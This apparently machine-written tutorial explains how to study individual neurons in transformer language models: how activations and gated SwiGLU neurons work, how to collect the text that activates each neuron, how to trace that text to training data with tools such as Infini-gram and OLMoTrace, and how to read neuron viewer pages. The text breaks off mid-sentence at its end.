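# Neurons and tokens in language models: finding what text activates a neuron and which neurons are related

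## Neurons, tokens and activations

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Much of its computation happens in units that researchers call neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and each one produces one number for every piece of text the model reads. The number may be large on one piece and close to zero on the next, and where it is large is usually the first clue to what the neuron does.

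Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this field as the study of a model through its internal computations, whereas behavioural study looks only at inputs and outputs. The motive is mostly practical. A test of outputs can show that a model behaved well on the test but not how it produced those outputs, so it gives little assurance about inputs that nobody tried.

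### From text to the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often including the space before it, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Outside the Latin alphabet, a token can be smaller than a character. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Arabic letter ث, which becomes two tokens. A neuron has a value at each token, so it has three values for a word of three tokens.

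Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model looks up each token in a table and fetches a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in a small model, several thousand in a large one). That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

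new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At each token, it gathers information from that token and the ones before it and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then does the same calculation separately at each position, using what the stream now holds there, and adds its result to the stream too.

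A neuron is part of the MLP, so its input is the vector at a single position. If its value depends on a word twenty tokens back, then attention in this layer or an earlier one has carried information about that word forward. Information can't move from later tokens to earlier ones, so in the phrase "once again", a neuron's value at "once" can't depend on "again".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another table to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a running sum, each score is also a sum, and analysts can calculate how much each component contributed to it. Normalisation complicates this by rescaling the vector before each block uses it. Analysts commonly treat the scale as fixed for a given text, so that the contributions still add up.

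### What one neuron computes

The MLP takes the vector from the stream, expands it into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The neurons are the numbers in the longer list after the nonlinear function. A label such as L23/N8079 gives the layer and the neuron's index within it, and software often counts both from zero.

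*Neuron Interpretation*, a course page by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives a small example. The incoming vector is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and the neuron's input weights are (0.34, −0.02, 1.01). Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The activation function here is ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer has the weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92). For the same vector its sum is −3.018, which ReLU turns into zero, so this neuron is off.

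The weighted sum measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction of the weights. One can therefore think of the weights as a pattern and of the activation as the strength of the match. The neuron also has output weights, a vector as long as the residual stream. The model multiplies this output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. If the output vector of the first neuron were (0.5, −1, 0), it would add (0.333, −0.666, 0). In general a plain neuron adds

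ReLU(w_in · x) · w_out

where x is the vector from the stream, and the MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions. The direction in which a neuron writes is the same for every text. Only the amount varies.

The nonlinear function is also why researchers study single neurons. Ferrando and colleagues point out that without it, one could rotate the hidden values into any other set of axes, undo the rotation in the output weights, and get a model that behaves identically, so no axis would be special. A function that acts on each value separately prevents this, which makes it more likely, though it doesn't guarantee, that individual values mean something. This argument applies only to the hidden values. The MLP's outputs are not neurons, because the output weights have mixed the hidden values together, so a recording made at that point will not contain neuron activations.

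The baseline model in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) is small by today's standards, but it has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 encoder layers. That comes to 36,864 activations per token and about 19 million for a 512-token text. The formula above no longer fits most current models because of the changes proposed in the same paper.

### Gated neurons

Shazeer tried MLPs in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. One set of weights gives the gate reading, g = w_gate · x. Another gives the input reading, u = w_in · x. In the version known as SwiGLU the activation is

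Swish(g) · u

and the neuron adds Swish(g) · u · w_out to the stream. Swish(g) is g / (1 + e^−g), a smoothed ReLU. For a large positive g it is nearly g, and for a large negative g it is nearly zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. That dip turns out to matter.

Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third to offset the extra weights and keep the comparison fair. The gated model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (an error measure) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. He had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) adds OLMo, Mistral and Yi. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which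 replaces Swish with GELU.

With this change, the gate reading and the input reading can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. The examples below use gate readings of 2 and −2 (Swish(2) = 1.76, Swish(−2) = −0.24) and input readings of 3 and −3.

| Gate reading g | Input reading u | Swish(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
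| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

A neuron with a strongly negative activation still affects the stream. At −5.28 it subtracts its output vector as strongly as it adds it at 5.28. When the gate and input readings are both negative, the activation is small and positive, which is easy to mistake for a weak case of the first row. An activation of 0.72 could come from two negative readings or from a gate of 2 and an input reading of 0.41, and the activation alone doesn't show which. A very negative gate effectively turns the neuron off. Swish(−6) is about −0.015, so with u at −3 the activation is 0.04.

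Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the sign of all of a gated neuron's input and output weights reverses the sign of its activations but leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation can therefore be interpreted only together with the direction of its output vector.

A neuron's weaker activations can be the more informative ones. Neuron L31/N9634 of the model OLMo-7B has an output vector that raises the probability of the word "again". *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that its activations run from −5.12 to 3.48, and that the strongest ones at either end have no obvious link to "again". The link appears when both readings are negative, on tokens such as "once" where "again" could well follow. The activation there never exceeds 1.58, so a list of the strongest values would miss these cases.

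### Three questions about a neuron

Descriptions of a neuron often conflate three questions: what text activates it, what its activation does to the model's output, and how it relates to other neurons. A correct answer to one may leave the others unanswered.

Gerstner and Schütze compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. They found enrichment neurons, which add more of the direction they detect, and depletion neurons, which remove it. An enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron that are both active when the model is about to predict "review" could have much the same list of activating text but opposite effects on the prediction. Confusing the two is a real possibility, because enrichment dominates in the early-middle layers of all 12 models and later layers tend more towards depletion.

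A model can also contain information that has little effect on its output. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes a translation system whose own translations had the right tense 79 per cent of the time, although a separate classifier could predict tense from the system's internal vectors about 90 per cent of the time. Barez and colleagues therefore would say that a neuron corresponds to "blue" only if its value is high on that word and near zero elsewhere, and changing the value pushes the output towards or away from blue things.

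Two neurons may be related because they behave alike, meaning they are active on the same text, or because one influences the other. In a single pass through the model, neurons in the same layer can't influence each other, because each receives its input before any of them has produced an output. They can still behave almost identically.

Researchers have worked longest on the question of what makes a unit active. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted the hidden units of recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, and found that they followed grammatical relations such as agreement in an artificial language. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and others inspected recurrent networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Vision researchers had already begun looking for the input that activates a unit most, and in 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed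 computing it directly. LSTMVis, a tool for recurrent networks, appeared in 2018, followed by NeuroX, which let users search for individual neurons and rank them. For transformers, Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope (2022) showed the examples that most strongly activated each neuron in a range of models. Neuronpedia followed in 2023, and OpenAI's neuron viewer, with descriptions by GPT-4, in 2024. GLUScope, which is built around the four sign combinations, appeared in 2026.

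### Why one neuron answers to several things

Anyone who browses such a database soon finds a neuron whose examples seem unrelated. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that a layer often contains both clean and polysemantic neurons, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic. Feucht and Bau describe similar results from Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found early-layer neurons that were active on many unrelated short phrases and middle-layer neurons that were active on a single subject, such as Python code.

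The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. In a made-up example with two neurons, A and B, whose activations are either 0 or 1, citations activate only A, Korean text activates only B, and HTTP requests activate both. A later layer can distinguish all three, because A minus B is positive only for citations, B minus A only for Korean, and A plus B minus 1 only for HTTP requests. Yet A viewed on its own seems to respond to two unrelated things, citations and HTTP requests. The scheme fails when citations and Korean occur on the same token, because both neurons are then active, just as they are for an HTTP request. Superposition works well only if such overlaps are rare, so the theory predicts it for things that are sparse in the training data.

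Bricken and colleagues had hoped to get clean neurons by training models without superposition. They gave up on the idea because of an argument that ordinary language-model training favours polysemantic neurons, which respond to several kinds of text, even when superposition is impossible. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and text of four equally common kinds, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the model is certain there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, and nothing is in superposition because there is only one neuron.

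### Neurons or features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to look for combinations of neurons that may be the meaningful units. It turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at any token, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total size of the numbers in the list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, and each feature has a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons.

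Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied most closely a run with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Only one neuron had any Arabic text in its top 20 examples, and that was a single example. One of the team also scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The score depended partly on how specific and consistent an explanation was, and a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, which were scored separately at different strengths of activation. The gap is large, but it comes from one annotator and a model far smaller than any in use.

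Results like this drew many researchers away from neurons, and by mid-2024 others had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters. But an SAE is a second network with its own failings. In the 2023 study, replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones kept 79 per cent of the MLP's improvement to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 features, 256 for every neuron, raised that to 94.5 per cent. No feature accounts for the remaining computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that features split into finer ones and absorb parts of each other, so a feature for a general category may fail to fire on cases that a narrower one now covers. They also note that supervised methods, which start from labelled examples, often beat SAEs at practical tasks. Gerstner and Schütze cite four studies from 2025 in which SAEs did not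 always beat baselines.

The case for neurons has grown stronger as a result, helped by Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. But *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls the adequacy of raw neurons as a basis "unsettled", and the polysemantic neurons described in 2023 still exist. Gurnee and colleagues took a position in between, that the interpretable unit is a combination of a few neurons, or sometimes a single neuron.

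The procedure for finding activating text is much the same for neurons and features. Text is run through the model, the unit's activation is stored at each token, and the results are sorted. Neurons are part of the model, and their values are the ones it computes with. Features require an SAE trained for that model and layer, which many models don't have.

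## Collecting the text that activates each neuron and finding its source

Storing every activation and sorting the results afterwards is practical only for a small model or a small corpus. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in all. At two bytes per activation, a modest corpus of 20 million tokens would need

20,000,000 × 458,752 × 2 bytes ≈ 18 terabytes

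and nobody would ever look at most of those values. People who build these collections instead keep a short list for each neuron and throw away the rest as they go.

### Keeping a running list

The procedure is the same for any model whose activations one can read:

1. Choose a corpus, cut it into texts of a fixed maximum length, and number them.
2. Run the model on a batch of texts and read each neuron's activations, after the nonlinear function and (in a gated model) after the multiplication.
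3. For each neuron, take the highest activation in each text and compare it with the weakest entry on that neuron's list of k examples. If it is higher, it replaces that entry.
4. With every entry, store the activation, the document number and the token position.
5. When the corpus runs out, look up the text for the entries that are left.

Suppose k is 3 and a neuron's list holds the activations 9.1, 7.4 and 6.2. The next text peaks at 5.9, so the list doesn't change. The one after that, document 51,207, peaks at 6.8 on its 312th token, so the entry (6.8, 51207, 312) replaces the 6.2. A text now needs a peak above 6.8 to enter the list. Updates soon become rare. If the texts come in random order, a list of 32 receives about 32 × (1 + ln(n/32)) entries over n texts, or about 400 for 4 million texts.

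Keeping 32 entries for every neuron in Llama-3-8B takes 176 megabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the full record, if the activation, document number and position use four bytes each. Storing a document number instead of the text also lets a viewer show more of the surrounding passage later. The program still needs space for one batch at a time, since a single text of 128 tokens produces 117 megabytes of activations across the whole model.

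A gated neuron needs at least a second list, for its most negative activations. A separate list for each of the four sign combinations is better, because the "again" neuron described earlier shows its clearest pattern in a combination where the activations are small.

### Some real collections

Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope still draws on more text than any other older collection. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes a tool that republishes Neuroscope's data for 25 models. Neuroscope has 20 texts per neuron, taken from a corpus that depends on what the model trained on. Nanda ran some models over 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, others over 2 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed corpus, and others over 1.4 billion tokens of web text (C4) and 0.3 billion of Python code.

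In later papers, Garde and colleagues say those texts are 1,024 tokens long, while Gerstner and Schütze say 2,048. The higher figure can't be right for all 25 models, because the GPT-2 models on the site can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once. Counting the tokens on one of a model's pages gives the length for that model.

One person with one GPU can collect the text that activates each neuron in a model the size of Llama-3-8B. A public collection for that model holds 32 snippets of 64 tokens for every neuron, more than 14 million snippets in total. Building it required running 4 million segments of 128 tokens through the model, which took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, or roughly 12,000 tokens per second. At that speed, 9 billion tokens would take nearly nine days.

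To save memory, they ranked each segment by the activation at one fixed position, the 96th token. Every snippet therefore has its peak in the middle, with text on both sides. However, only 4 million of the 512 million tokens the model processed were eligible for the lists, which matters for rare text. The last column below gives the expected number of eligible occurrences of a word that appears once in every ten million tokens, assuming it is equally common in each corpus. GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's tool for gated neurons, is included for comparison.

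| Collection | Tokens run | Kept per neuron | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope, OpenWebText | 9 billion | 20 texts | 900 |
| Neuroscope, the Pile | 2 billion | 20 texts | 200 |
| Neuroscope, C4 and Python | 1.7 billion | 20 texts | 170 |
| Llama-3-8B | 512 million, of which 4 million ranked | 32 snippets | 0.4 |
| GLUScope | 20 million | 16 texts per list | 2 |

A neuron that responds only to that word would show a clear pattern in Neuroscope, but in the Llama-3-8B collection it would probably look like noise, because there is a good chance that none of the ranked tokens is an instance of the word.

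Neuronpedia, the largest site for browsing such data, began in 2023 by combining OpenAI's and Neuroscope's material on GPT-2 Small, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. For years afterward it hosted mostly SAE features, some with data collected from much less text. For one feature, Neuronpedia lists 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. In November 2026 it returned to neurons, adding data on 8.6 million of them in nine models. Storing those neurons' complete activations on 20 million tokens would take 344 terabytes, while Neuronpedia says everything it hosts takes just over five terabytes.

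### Choosing the corpus

The best corpus is the model's own training data, because training on that text set the neuron's weights, but it often isn't available. Meta has not released Llama 3's training data, so the collection above uses FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo largely because its training data is public.

A poor match between the corpus and the neuron is hard to notice, because the procedure returns the 32 highest-scoring passages even if, for example, the neuron responds to HTTP requests and the corpus contains none. Those passages may even share a pattern, and a different corpus may give the same neuron a different and equally convincing one. A simple check is to run the procedure on a second corpus and compare the neuron's peak activations. If its activation peaks at 2 on educational web pages and 11 on server logs, the web pages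 probably lack whatever it mainly responds to.

A random sample of a chat model's training data will also contain few of the conversations used in the last stage of training, because they are a tiny share of the total. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training data of the chat model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and only 1.6 billion of its 4,611 billion tokens come from that stage. A random sample of 20 million tokens would include about 7,000 of them. To study neurons for refusals or for the start of a reply, it is better to run a separate corpus of conversations through the model and keep separate lists of the text that activates each neuron.

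### Context, duplicates and weaker activations

A neuron's value can depend on anything earlier in the text, so short texts miss responses that depend on distant context. On average, a token has 63.5 tokens before it in a 128-token text and 511.5 in a 1,024-token text. Ranking at the 96th token gives each Llama-3-8B snippet a decent amount of context, but not enough to reveal a neuron that tracks whether a contract defined a term two pages earlier. Longer texts take more compute per token because attention compares each token with all the ones before it.

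The first token can also affect a neuron's activations. Gerstner and Schütze put an end-of-text marker at the start of every text, which the TransformerLens library does by default but Hugging Face's library does not. Someone who re-runs a stored example without the marker may get different activations from the ones on record.

Each document should get at most one entry per list. Otherwise a page that repeats the same phrase forty times can fill the list and make the neuron look far more specific than it is. This rule doesn't catch copies of a page, though. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in OLMo's pre-training data, so twenty entries from twenty documents could come from only two web pages. It helps to compare the tokens around a new peak with those around the existing entries, and to skip the new peak if they are identical.

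The strongest examples are also an unusual sample. If Neuroscope's texts are 1,024 tokens long, its 20 examples from OpenWebText are the top 20 of about 8.8 million, or one text in 440,000. Garde and colleagues warn that a neuron's behaviour on such examples may not represent its behaviour in general, so a good collection also includes some ordinary ones. Saving every neuron's activation at 10,000 random tokens takes only about 9 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B, and it shows how often each neuron is active and what its mid-range activations are.

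With those values, one can divide a neuron's range into bands and keep, say, ten random examples from each. A standard method called reservoir sampling does this without knowing in advance how many tokens will fall in each band. It keeps the first ten tokens in a band. After that, it keeps the n-th token with probability 10/n, so the 500th has a 2 per cent chance, and each newly kept token replaces a random one of the ten. At the end of the run, every token in the band has had the same chance of being in the final sample.

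### From a snippet to its document

A stored document number identifies the document as long as the corpus version and the order in which the program read the documents are also recorded. Many web corpora store each page's URL with its text, so the text can also be traced to the original site.

That is enough to explain where one snippet came from, but it doesn't show how common the wording is. If the corpus is a stand-in for the training data, as FineWeb-Edu is for Llama 3, it also doesn't show whether the model trained on the passage. Finding that out requires searching the training data, which is possible only if the developer has published it. The data is also too big to scan for every question. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, for example, trained on 3.2 billion documents.

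Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine for this purpose. It relies on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. They illustrate it with the string "aabaca". Counting positions from zero, the sorted list is:

| Text from this position to the end | Position |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
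| abaca | 1 |
| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

All the places where a phrase occurs are now next to each other. The first four rows begin with "a", and only the row at position 1 begins with "ab". To find a phrase, the program repeatedly checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list and discards the other half. It runs this search once for the first matching row and once for the last. The number of rows from the first match to the last is the count, and those rows give every position. Each search of a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 halvings.

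Infini-gram needs a lot of disk space to search quickly. It uses two bytes for each token and five for the token's pointer in the sorted list, so an index of OLMo 2's training data takes up about 32 terabytes. But the index can stay on disk during a search, and the length of the phrase hardly affects the speed. In tests on RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took about 19 milliseconds whether it had five tokens or a thousand.

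### One query, step by step

Infini-gram uses the phrase "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" as one of its examples. If a neuron's activation peaks on "Modern" in a snippet containing this phrase, someone might want to know where the phrase could have appeared in the model's training data.

The engine splits the phrase into tokens with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which was used to build the index. The query therefore has to be text rather than token numbers from the neuron's model, which may use a different tokenizer. The two binary searches then find the first and last of the 42 matching rows, one for each time the phrase occurs. Each row points to a place in the corpus. A second file lists where every document begins, and the engine runs another binary search on it to find the document that contains that place. A third file holds the document's metadata, such as its source and web address.

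In all 42 cases the next token is "Approach", because the phrase is the start of a textbook's title. The neuron might detect the title, or it might be active whenever the model is about to predict "Approach". More examples of the same text can't show which explanation is right, so the next step would be to run the model on other sentences that lead up to "Approach".

Anyone can run such a query without building an index. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* offers the full training data of three OLMo models, as well as Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The service had processed over 700 million queries by July 2025, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). A newer version, Infini-gram mini, uses a compressed index that is smaller than the text it covers. Xu (2025) used it to index 83 terabytes of internet text in 99 days on one machine. Infini-gram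 mini's *API Endpoint* includes Common Crawl's January 2025 web crawl and takes any string as a query. It has separate commands to count matches, find them and fetch a document.

A sensible first phrase to search for is eight to fifteen tokens long and includes the peak and at least one unusual word. Three common words will match millions of documents, and a whole paragraph may match none because a single quotation mark differs. If the search finds nothing, the next step is to shorten the phrase.

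### OLMoTrace

Choosing phrases by hand gets tedious with twenty snippets per neuron. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), chooses them automatically. Ai2 built it to trace a model's answers, but the same method would work on an activating snippet, and the core software is open source. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Ai2 has since added OLMoTrace to its Olmo 3 models.

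For every position in a text, OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretch starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. Because the list is sorted, this takes one search per position rather than separate searches for two tokens, three tokens and so on. Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" again and the text is "abacb". The whole string isn't in the corpus, but it would fall between "abaca" and "aca" in the sorted list. It shares its first four letters with "abaca" and only its first letter with "aca". No other row can match more of the beginning of the text than these two neighbours do, so the longest match is "abac".

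The program then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It also rejects matches that begin or end partway through a word or run past the end of a sentence. Barez and colleagues show the result for a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. Two of the matches are "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". If any training document had contained both in a row, the program would have found one longer match, so the model seems to have joined two separate passages from its training data.

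Most matches are uninteresting, so OLMoTrace keeps only one for every 20 tokens of text, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It keeps the least likely matches, calculating how likely each one is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Three common tokens with a frequency of 1 in 100 give one in a million, while two rare ones at 1 in 100,000 give one in ten billion, so OLMoTrace prefers the shorter match. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but the documents they got were less relevant. For each match, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, then ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

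All this took an average of 4.46 seconds for 98 real answers. Reading the disk takes most of that time. Each token needs about 960 reads, because the search range is halved about 40 times in each of the index's 12 parts, with two reads per halving. At 80,000 reads per second, the reads for a 100-token text take 1.2 seconds.

OLMoTrace is fast, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated its top document relevant in only 63 per cent of cases, and 55 per cent of its top five. A document can share an unusual phrase with a text and still be about something else. Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a match into shorter pieces, which occur in many files. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival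 method did, although it did better on passages of 7 tokens. Paraphrasing breaks up matches in ordinary prose in the same way.

### What a match does not show

Finding a training document that matches a neuron's top snippet provides no evidence that the neuron learned its function from that document. Liu and colleagues say that the documents OLMoTrace finds should not be read as having caused the model's output. The case for causation is even weaker for a neuron, because the search never uses the neuron's weights.

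A document caused a neuron to form if training without that document would have produced a different neuron. A match is poor evidence of this. A neuron can be strongly active on a passage the model never saw, since the activation depends only on the weights and the text. A passage the model did see may have made no difference. If 42 documents contain a book title, removing one leaves 41, and thousands of other titles that also activate the neuron may have influenced it more. The documents that mattered most could even be ones that don't activate the neuron now, if training on them stopped it from activating on similar text.

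The direct test would be to train the model again without the document. Apart from the expense, a new run with a different random start may not put anything comparable at the same layer and index. Training-data attribution tries to estimate the answer without retraining. The classic method, influence functions, asks what would happen to some quantity f if a training document z counted slightly more. The estimate is

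influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the document, ∇f is the gradient of the quantity, and H describes how the total error curves around the trained weights. Take a model with two weights and ignore H. If ∇L(z) is (−2, 1), giving the document more weight moves the weights in the direction (2, −1), because training goes against the gradient. If ∇f is (0.5, 0), then f goes up by 1 for each unit of extra weight. For a neuron, f could be its activation on a chosen snippet, and a high score would mean that the document pushed the neuron towards firing there. That is a claim about influence, which a phrase match can't make.

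The method is hard to scale because it needs a gradient for every candidate document and some way of handling H, which is too large to write down for a model with billions of weights. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable for trillions of tokens, so they matched words instead. Researchers have made it work on smaller sets of documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to estimate which kinds of training document shaped Olmo's answers to questions about people's beliefs and intentions.

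Such estimates are hard to check. *TRAK* (2023) introduces a faster attribution method and uses a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, then select the facts it gets right only after this training. An attribution method scores well if it retrieves abstracts that state those facts. This is a reasonable proxy, but an abstract can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it, so the score partly rewards finding text that matches the fact. For most work on neurons, a practical compromise is to use phrase search to find candidates and describe them as places where the model could have been exposed to the text.

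### Generating text instead of searching for it

A corpus contains only text that somebody has written, so another method is to construct an input that makes the neuron as active as possible. Vision researchers do this by starting with a random image and repeatedly changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The result is often a recognisable picture.

Text can't be changed in small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "once" and "never". Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. In 2018 Nina Poerner, Benjamin Roth and Hinrich Schütze instead let each position hold a weighted blend of tokens, improved the blend step by step, and used Gumbel-softmax to push it towards a single token. In a network trained on image captions, the resulting short phrases activated the target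 neurons more strongly than the best phrases from a simple corpus search. Attempts to do the same with BERT, an early transformer, mostly failed.

In 2024 Ben Thompson, Zygimantas Straznickas and Michael Sklar had more success with a method adapted from attacks on chatbots. It uses real tokens at every step. There are about 500,000 ways to change one token in a ten-token text, so the method uses the gradient to roughly predict which changes would raise the activation. It then runs the model on only a selection of the promising changes, keeps the best results and repeats.

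Searching only for high activation tends to produce gibberish, so researchers also penalize text that the model assigns a low probability. Suppose one candidate has an activation of 12 and an improbability of 9, and another has 10 and 4. If the score is the activation minus a tenth of the improbability, the first candidate scores higher, at 11.1 to 9.6. If it subtracts half the improbability instead, the second, more natural text scores higher, at 8 to 7.5. Running the search with several different weights produces texts that range from fluent to strange.

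Generated text is most useful for checking an idea about a neuron that came from corpus text. If the top corpus snippets are all about cricket but the generated texts are full of tennis, the neuron may respond to sport in general, and the corpus may have contained a lot of cricket. A strange generated text with a very high activation is harder to use. It shows that the neuron can respond to that string, but the model may never receive similar input, and a description based on it could be wrong for all the text that people write.

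## Reading a neuron's page in a viewer

Most people read these collections in a viewer rather than as raw files. A viewer is a web page or program that gives each neuron its own page with activating text and some statistics. Panels vary between viewers, but the reading order below works for most of them. It leaves the written description until late because, after reading "words about cricket", it is hard not to see cricket in the examples.

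Neuron 456 in one of Neuroscope's single-layer models is an easy case to learn on. In its top examples, activation peaks on the token " the" directly after " love", and the text seems to come from comments on arts and crafts blogs.

### How often the neuron fires

Many of Neuronpedia's pages give an activation density, the share of tokens on which the unit is active. An SAE feature that responds to text about neurons in the brain has a density of 0.033 per cent, or about one token in 3,000. The feature for the word "density" has a density of 0.216 per cent, or about one token in 460. Readers can use the density to rule out some explanations of what a unit detects. Full stops are more common than one token in 3,000, so a unit that fires that rarely can't be a detector of them. Nor can a unit be specific to brain science if it fires on a third of all tokens.

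Density is harder to define for a neuron than for an SAE feature. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, but neuron activation functions such as GELU and Swish almost never return exactly zero. Swish(−3) is −0.14, so counting non-zero values would give nearly every neuron a density close to 100 per cent. Some researchers count only positive values, which ignores the strong negative activations of gated neurons. A better threshold is a fraction of the neuron's strongest recorded activation. If that is 8, one might count the tokens where the activation is above 4 or below −4. A neuron's density is hard to interpret unless the viewer also gives the threshold.

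The figure depends on the corpus too. A neuron for Python code will activate rarely on educational web pages and often on a site that hosts code.

### The top examples

The largest panel usually shows the texts with the highest activations, with each token coloured by the neuron's activation on it. It's best to start with the most strongly coloured token and read backwards, since only that token and the ones before it can have affected the activation. It also helps to check the next token, in case the neuron is active because the model is about to predict it.

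The uncoloured tokens are informative too. A blog comment usually contains " the" several times. If neuron 456 is active only on the one after " love", the token " the" alone isn't enough to activate it. Attention must have carried information about " love" one position forward.

Twenty consistent examples are good evidence that a neuron responds strongly to a pattern, but weak evidence that it responds to nothing else. If one in ten of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly had a different pattern, a random sample of twenty would include none of them 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). A pattern that always produces slightly lower activations would hardly ever appear in the panel, however common it was.

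The top examples alone also don't show why craft blogs appear among them. Neuron 456 may activate on " love the" only in chatty, admiring text, or people may simply write "love the" most often on craft blogs.

### Examples from lower ranges

OpenAI's neuron viewer partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023) describes the data behind it, which includes each neuron's top texts, random texts from several quantiles of its activations, and a completely random sample. A quantile here is a band of texts ranked by activation, such as those between the top 10 and the top 25 per cent.

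Further down the ranking, the pattern may get broader or disappear. For neuron 456, mid-ranked examples with " the" after " enjoy" and " like" would suggest that the neuron responds to liking in general, and most strongly to " love". Mid-ranked examples about tax law would suggest that it is polysemantic. If the second-highest band looks like the random sample, a description based on the top texts covers only a small part of the neuron's activity.

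A neuron's weaker activations may also matter. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only the examples that activated it most strongly. They then found behaviours that depended on weaker activations, where their descriptions might not apply.

### The tokens it promotes and suppresses

This panel comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a corpus. For each token in the vocabulary, OpenAI multiplies the neuron's output vector by the weights of the final normalisation and by the token's vector, number by number, then adds up the products. For example, with the earlier output vector (0.5, −1, 0), normalisation weights of 1 and a token vector of (2, −1, 3), the result is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. With an activation of 0.666, the neuron would raise that token's score by 1.33, apart from the effect of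 rescaling. Viewers list the tokens with the highest and lowest results, often under the headings "positive logits" and "negative logits".

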